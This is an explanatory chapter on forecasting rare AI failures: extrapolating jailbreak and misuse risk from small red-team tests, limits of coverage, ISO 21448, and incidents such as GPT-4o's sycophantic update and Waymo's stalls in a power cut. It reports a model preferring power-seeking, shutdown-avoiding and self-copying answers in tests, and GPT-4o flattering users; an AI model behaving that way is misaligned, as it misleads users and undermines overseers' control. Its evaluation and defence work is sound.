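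Suppose a tester tries each of many harmful requests once, and 1% succeed. If every request has a 1% chance of success, 63% of them would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the figure would stay at 1%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that a fixed number of attempts per problem leaves a range of possible results for any larger number of attempts, however many problems the tester has. To get a single forecast, the tester must assume how success probabilities are distributed across requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), for example, assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed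 within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

That forecast covers more attempts at the same requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk from queries that nobody has tested. They start from each query's elicitation probability *p*(*x*). For *n* deployment queries, they define three measures of risk:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
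- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once, which is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*(*xᵢ*)).

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

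The score rises with *p* and can take any value, so a forecast made on this scale never exceeds 100% when converted back. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

where *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer.

The assumption comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. One is the Gumbel family. A Gumbel variable with location μ and scale β exceeds ψ with probability

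$$1-\exp\bigl(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\bigr)\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

when ψ is large, and the logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line with *a* = −1/β and *b* = μ/β. Jones and colleagues expect this family partly by analogy with the way a language model's error falls as its training grows. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the line is straight.

The tester fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Write *Q*(*n*) for the score that one query in *n* exceeds (a different *Q* from the test distribution). By definition, *S* equals 1/*n* at that score, so

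$$-\ln n=a\,Q(n)+b\;\Rightarrow\;Q(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

The paper prints ln *n* − *b* in this last formula, which is a sign error. Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\ln p=e^{-Q(n)}=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Since *a* is negative, every tenfold increase in *n* divides −ln *p* by the same number. Suppose a test finds that the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold step divides it by 1.5:

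| Rarity of the query | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The misprinted formula would have given 99.6% for the top 1 in 100,000.

For a deployment of 100,000 queries, the forecast worst-query risk is therefore 1.7%. The aggregate risk is about 12%, because many queries with lower failure probabilities also contribute. Only about one query in 2.4 billion would fail more than half the time.

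Small measurement errors grow as the line is extrapolated. If the measured value at the top 1 in 1,000 had been 2 in 10,000 instead, the worst-query forecast would rise from 1.7% to 3.9%. The behaviour frequency would rise by a much larger factor, from one query in 2.4 billion to about one in 150 million.

### Results on models from 2024

The main experiments covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries intended to extract a key fact. Jones and colleagues then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the fact, which can be calculated exactly from a single run. This takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information.

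They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also made forecasts from a log-normal fit, which draws a bell curve through all the scores and so lets ordinary queries determine the tail. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
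| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The straight line did better throughout, and it underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. (A bell curve also belongs to the Gumbel family, so choosing the right family is not enough.)

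An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average error fell from about 100-fold in tests with 100 queries to about 20-fold in tests with 1,000.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a better figure, with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 correct to within a factor of ten. This may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. In the paper's detailed results, forecasts to 90,000 were more accurate than forecasts to 80,000 at every test size. Longer extrapolations should be harder, so chance probably improved the results at 90,000.

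For behaviour frequency, averaging the straight-line forecasts from many random test sets halved the error. About half of the error therefore came from which queries happened to be in the test, and a developer with only one test set can't remove that part by averaging.

A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a keyword for the dangerous fact. The method's forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the change 75% of the time. That figure doesn't count false alarms, which matter because the method tends to overestimate.

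The misaligned choices came from 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. Here the "queries" were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, written for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The worst-query forecasts differed from the true probability by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Many of these cases were easy because the model already preferred the misaligned answer under some system prompt in the test. In the other cases, the errors were 0.14 for the worst-query forecasts and 0.18 for the log-normal fit. A model's answers to two-choice questions may also not reliably predict what it does when it can act freely.

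Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to plan red teaming. With a fixed budget, a team can generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

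### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on recent commercial models. Eshra and colleagues studied two such models, but they used nested sampling instead of extrapolation.

In the closest replication, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested eleven open models from 2025, drawn from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic. The elicitation probability was the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. They made forecasts from 44 prompts and compared them with results from deployment sets of several sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was the worst underestimate, the true worst probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

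This test is harsher than the original, with fewer prompts and a result taken from each model's worst case. But its errors underestimate the risk, which is the more dangerous error, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly overestimated it. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method tends to overestimate when the tail is straight, because it plots the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 score. On the plot's logarithmic scale, that score is rarer on average, so the line tends to run too high. A tail that bends upwards, or a rare group of riskier prompts, can outweigh this bias.

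Angell and colleagues forecast harm on unseen queries without fitting a line. Using the elicitation probabilities they had estimated by importance sampling, they calculated the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds a threshold τ:

$$1-F(\tau)^n,$$

where *F*(τ) is the share of queries at or below the threshold. If 2 in 1,000 test queries exceed 10%, the chance that at least one of 500 new queries does is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell and colleagues present this as an application of extreme-value theory, but they take *F* directly from the test data and don't use the theory's limiting shapes.

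They tested it on their 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% as the test and the other 70% as the deployment. The predictions matched the outcomes well at several thresholds. However, they seem to have split the data by rewording rather than by request. If so, nearly every request appeared in both parts, and the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the test. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the test contained. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeds the threshold, it gives a probability of zero for any *n*, although by the rule of three as many as one query in 800 could still exceed it.

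The two methods complement each other. Jones and colleagues used fixed sentences because sampling took a lot of compute, and importance sampling could give better estimates of the elicitation probabilities they fit their line to.

### Where the line can break

The test and deployment queries have to come from the same distribution. Suppose somebody posts advice online for getting past a chatbot's safety training, and the riskiest queries all become 1,000 times as common. The worst of 100,000 queries would then be as risky as the worst of 100 million was before, and in the worked example its elicitation probability would be 30% instead of 1.7%. Schwarzer and Niekum measured a similar effect with a small model that had to keep a password secret. When they drew the test queries from the mildest attempts to extract the password and the deployment queries from the rest, the typical forecast error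 rose from about 57-fold to about 5,000-fold.

A forecast can miss the worst case even when the total variation distance between the two distributions is small, because two especially dangerous queries in a million would hardly change the distance but would determine the worst case. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real queries after release, which would help with gradual changes.

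The tail also has to continue smoothly. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the harmful answers to any query. No elicitation probability can then exceed 1%, but the line would continue to 1.7% and beyond. A tail can also be straight on one scale and curved on another. If the tester in the worked example had drawn the line through the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the forecast from the same two measurements would have been 50% for the top 1 in 100,000 queries instead of 1.7%. Both scales are reasonable, and the tester can't tell from two data points which is right.

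Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that the choice of scale can change which family a tail seems to fit. He used a toxicity classifier to score the responses of four open models to 30,000 prompts. The tails looked much heavier than a Gumbel tail on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, but were close to Gumbel in log-odds. The apparent heaviness was an effect of the original scale's upper limit.

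A forecast also needs enough data near the tail. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou found a large difference in tail shape between a model and a slightly perturbed copy of it. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about 30 times smaller. A standard test of fit had found no problem with the pilot. Zhou calculates that detecting even a moderate difference in shape takes at least 1,570 observations in the tail. Jones and colleagues need only ten because they assume the tail's shape, but ten are too few to check that assumption.

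The ten points must also be measurable. If none of a query's sampled responses is a failure, its estimated elicitation probability is zero. The score is undefined at zero, so the query can't be used to fit the line.

A grader's false alarms can make a model look worse in the test but safer in the forecast. If the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 good responses, the two measured probabilities in the worked example become 0.100% and 0.110%. The line through them is almost flat and gives a forecast of 0.13% for the top 1 in 100,000, about one-thirteenth of the forecast without false alarms.

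Even a careful grader needs a definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a much simpler forecast, multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, and shows how the definition changes the result. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses and Gemma in almost none, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1%. Which model seems worse, and by how much, therefore depends on which of these behaviors counts as a failure.

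### A small group missing from the test

The most dangerous case is when the test misses a small group of scenarios that behaves differently from the rest. Suppose customers can also talk the refund agent into forbidden refunds, with elicitation probabilities like those in the worked example. In a test of 1,000 random conversations, the ten highest scores would almost certainly all come from persuasive customers. The line through them might be perfectly straight and would predict about 13 forbidden refunds a day.

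The stale-data fault has no effect on that line. If a shared cause made its three conditions occur together in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the test would still have a 90% chance of containing no such conversations. The fault would then cause the agent to pay 1,000 forbidden refunds a day, nearly 80 times the forecast total. Adding persuasive customers to the test would make the line more precise but wouldn't make the forecast more accurate.

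A tester who knows about such a group can sample and forecast it separately. Without that knowledge, no choice of curve helps, because scores on common scenarios may contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model itself. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, use the first to forecast results on the second, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

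In their password game, prompts optimised to extract the password made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. It also reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and at that level nobody needs an accurate forecast. A gentler version, which changes the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts. (Earlier training runs on the toxic prompts had ruined the models, which answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks.)

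This works only for groups that someone has included in the training prompts. Training against a score can also move failures to parts of the reply that the score doesn't measure. Here the score covered only the first token of each reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 complete replies from a larger version of the model. Before training, 388 of them contained the password, and after training, none did.

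## Unforeseen scenarios: failures outside every list and log

Schwarzer and Niekum could train a model against a small group of dangerous prompts because they knew the group existed. Testers can't do this for situations they haven't thought of. Some of these situations are merely rare and still fall within the tester's description. For example, running all 1,080 combinations would find the refund agent's stale-data fault. Other situations depend on something the description leaves out.

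Suppose the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses. A customer redirects a parcel to a friend's house, complains that it never arrived at home, and gets a refund. In terms of the six factors, this is a complaint about a late parcel with current data, an open account and consistent instructions. The shop counts that combination as tested because the agent has already passed tests of it, so the fraud doesn't appear as a gap in coverage.

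### Why full coverage doesn't limit total risk

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Coverage is relative to a description of the possible scenarios.
2. People base these descriptions on past experience and imagination.
3. New abilities, tools and events create situations that the descriptions can't express.
4. So even full coverage doesn't limit the total risk.

Coverage depends, by definition, on how the scenarios are described. If a share ε of deployment involves factors that the description leaves out, an agent that handles every listed scenario perfectly could still have a failure rate anywhere from zero to ε. The coverage figure gives no information about the size of ε.

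Descriptions mostly, but not always, come from experience and imagination. Automatically generated requests revealed two types of failure that were new to BMW's expert, and OpenAI's automated audit found calculator hacking, which was not on a list. But people had chosen which features the generated requests varied, and the audit could search only the kinds of conversation that people were already having.

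New situations arise as AI systems gain tools and are used in more places. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so it could not have happened before models had one. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that driverless taxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, keep encountering situations they have no prepared response for as the service expands to 15 US cities.

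However, deployed systems often fail in scenarios that the company already knew about. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents that included three of its cars entering a closed construction zone. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited repeated incursions into such zones, which earlier corrective actions had not stopped.

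The conclusion holds for coverage but not for all testing. A random sample of real conversations contains unlisted scenarios in roughly their true proportions, so the rule of three applies to them as well. If a thousand sampled conversations contain no failures, the total failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, even if nobody can describe the remaining failures. This bound holds only if the grader detects every failure and deployment stays the same after the test.

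### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards in driving systems that work as designed, has a procedure for scenarios that developers don't know about. It divides scenarios into four areas, shown here with invented examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | the car stops at an ordinary red light | low sun hides a red light from the camera, and the developers know this |
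| Unknown | a strange situation that the car would handle well | a reflection that nobody has noticed makes a red light look green |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. For known hazards, they improve the system or restrict its use, then test whether the change worked. To find unknown hazards, they explore real roads and run long tests with fleets of cars. A hazardous scenario found this way becomes a known one, which they can fix. Before release, they must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is below a stated limit. After release, they must monitor the cars in use, partly to check whether their estimate of that risk was right.

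The limit applies to a hazardous behaviour, whatever scenario causes it. Betschinske and colleagues explain the standard's emergency-brake example, in which unnecessary braking may happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developers count every unnecessary activation during test drives, including those with unforeseen causes. But they have to name each hazardous behaviour first and repeat the procedure for it, so an unnamed behaviour has no limit.

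The standard also lets developers set a behaviour aside if they judge that every hazard it could cause is harmless or generally controllable. A judgement that is correct for one car can be wrong for a fleet. A car that stops at a junction for two minutes is usually a nuisance, but hundreds of cars doing so on the same evening can block ambulances.

Like software faults, unknown hazards get harder to find as testing goes on. The unknown hazardous area can also grow again when a company updates its software or enters a new city, because either change may create hazards that earlier driving could not have revealed.

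### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

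OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before release. Its standard test sets measured mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it.

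OpenAI's test results for the update generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. But some of the experts who talk to each new model before release reported that it "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI chose the good results over the experts' impressions and released the update.

OpenAI had listed this failure but had not tested for it. Its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

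More scenarios with the same grading would not have helped. The flattery was common enough for OpenAI to notice within days, so it probably appeared often in the user trial, but the ratings counted a flattering answer as a success if the user enjoyed it. The update had also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the trial partly measured what training had rewarded.

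OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal and better use of memory, each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. That resembles a fault that occurs only when several factors combine. But OpenAI did test the combined model, though without a measure of sycophancy.

The way people used the model was closer to unforeseen. OpenAI writes that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use the company had seen less of even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery does more damage in such conversations than in a request for help with a spreadsheet, so a known fault had become more serious even though the fault had not changed.

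Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when the model's test results are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release. The sycophancy tests address only this failure, but giving more weight to hands-on testing could also stop the release of a model with a fault that nobody has named.

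### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could handle a single one.

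According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, traffic signals were dark from about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At around 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and the answers slowed. The cars are designed to wait for an answer, so some stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm.

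Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Not all of them were at dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one of which was the substation fire itself. (SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this must be the number of stops, since only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area.)

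The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

A car at a dark traffic signal needs a few seconds of a remote operator's time, but hundreds of cars can need more time than the operators have. Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per car, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost immediately. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next request will take seven and a half minutes to reach an operator.

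Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, also noted that some of the waiting robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent.

Waymo had designed for dark traffic signals, and its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. But neither its listed scenarios nor its experience covered correlated demand, with hundreds of cars needing the same operators at once. A description of one car's surroundings can't express this condition, because it doesn't include how many other cars are waiting.

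At a hearing of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026), Waymo's lawyer called the event "novel". The scale may have been new to Waymo's fleet, but a large power cut is foreseeable in a city where earthquakes are expected. A taxi drivers' representative at the hearing suggested that the evening might be a dress rehearsal for an earthquake.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, but not in every event that affects many cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell,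 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

### Describing and simulating more situations

The most direct remedy is to broaden the description. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that operational design domains written by experts are often incomplete, partly because people can hardly define in advance how all the conditions interact. Their method builds the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition *xᵢ* gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ(*x*), which is 1 at *xᵢ* and falls towards 0 further away. The functions combine into

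$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

and a new condition counts as inside the domain if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. For example, two nearby recordings that contribute 0.5 each give a total of 0.75.

This kind of monitor can detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar values. If the shop adapted it to the refund agent's factors, it could flag stale data, a closed account and conflicting instructions the first time they occurred together. But Christensen and colleagues choose the threshold to limit how often the monitor wrongly rejects ordinary conditions, which does not limit how often it misses hazards. The monitor also checks only the recorded factors, so it would not detect the redirected parcel.

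Simulators can produce situations that no log contains. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, which generates the camera images and laser-scanner data that a car would receive on an imaginary drive. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can control the simulation in several ways, including written prompts. Waymo's examples of rare events include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

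Simulation makes it much easier to test situations that somebody has imagined. But somebody still has to think of a car meeting an elephant, and testers can't learn from the simulator how often that will happen. The accuracy of a simulated event is hardest to check when the event is rare, because there are few real recordings for comparison. A tester could calculate an upper limit on the probability that a car fails in simulated floods, but applying that limit to real floods requires evidence that the simulation is accurate.

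Realistic images would also have been little help in preparing for the power cut. A simple model of hundreds of cars queuing for remote operators could have revealed the danger at almost no cost.

### Limiting the damage from what nobody imagined

Open-ended auditing means looking for anything wrong, without a fixed list. GPT-4o's expert testers were doing this when they noticed the model felt off. Auditors can also check a random sample of traffic, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. This can put an upper bound on how often an unlisted kind of misbehaviour occurs, but only if the auditors would recognise it.

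Restricting where a system operates can remove scenarios that nobody has thought of. Waymo's driverless cars can't fail on a Californian freeway as long as the freeway ban lasts and Waymo obeys it. But the restriction doesn't prevent unusual events inside the permitted area. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records how California had widened Waymo's area in stages since 2023, beginning with San Francisco and part of a neighbouring county. The power cut happened in the part where Waymo had operated longest. Before approving the next expansion in August 2026, the commission's staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions.

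Developers can also restrict what a system can do. If the shop's payment system stopped issuing refunds once they reached a daily total, the cap would limit the loss from any fault in the agent, including one nobody has imagined. It would also delay some legitimate refunds on busy days.

Staged release, in which a developer gives a new version to a few users first, puts an upper bound on the failure rate and limits the damage from failures. Suppose the shop sends a random 1% of its conversations to a new version for a day and finds no failures among 100,000. By the rule of three, the failure rate on such days is at most 3 in 100,000, or 300 failures a day at full scale. This bound covers unlisted scenarios, but not events that happen on other days or problems that arise only at full scale.

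Both cases show how small-scale testing or deployment can mislead. Waymo adopted its confirmation procedure during early deployment, and it worked in smaller outages but not in a much larger one. OpenAI's user trial was also small, and it didn't reveal the failure because the ratings didn't count flattery as a failure.

Monitoring limits how long a failure continues. OpenAI made its first correction about three days after the release began, and Waymo suspended its service about an hour after requests surged. Californian officials can now act faster. Under rules announced in April 2026, they can direct a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. They don't have to predict the emergency, although a car that is already stuck may be unable to obey. Monitoring is much less useful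 when a single action does all the harm, such as an agent permanently deleting a company's records.

After an incident, developers can add a test for it, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers also accept failures found by outsiders, check them, add them in numbered versions and credit the people who found them. These additions make it harder for an old failure to return unnoticed.

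A test based on a past incident probably helps less with new failures the more closely it copies that incident. A test with dark traffic signals would not have shown Waymo the risks of empty batteries or flooded streets. A more general test, in which many cars need the same limited resource at once, could cover shortages of operators, chargers and passable roads. Nobody seems to have measured how often a test based on one incident catches a different one.
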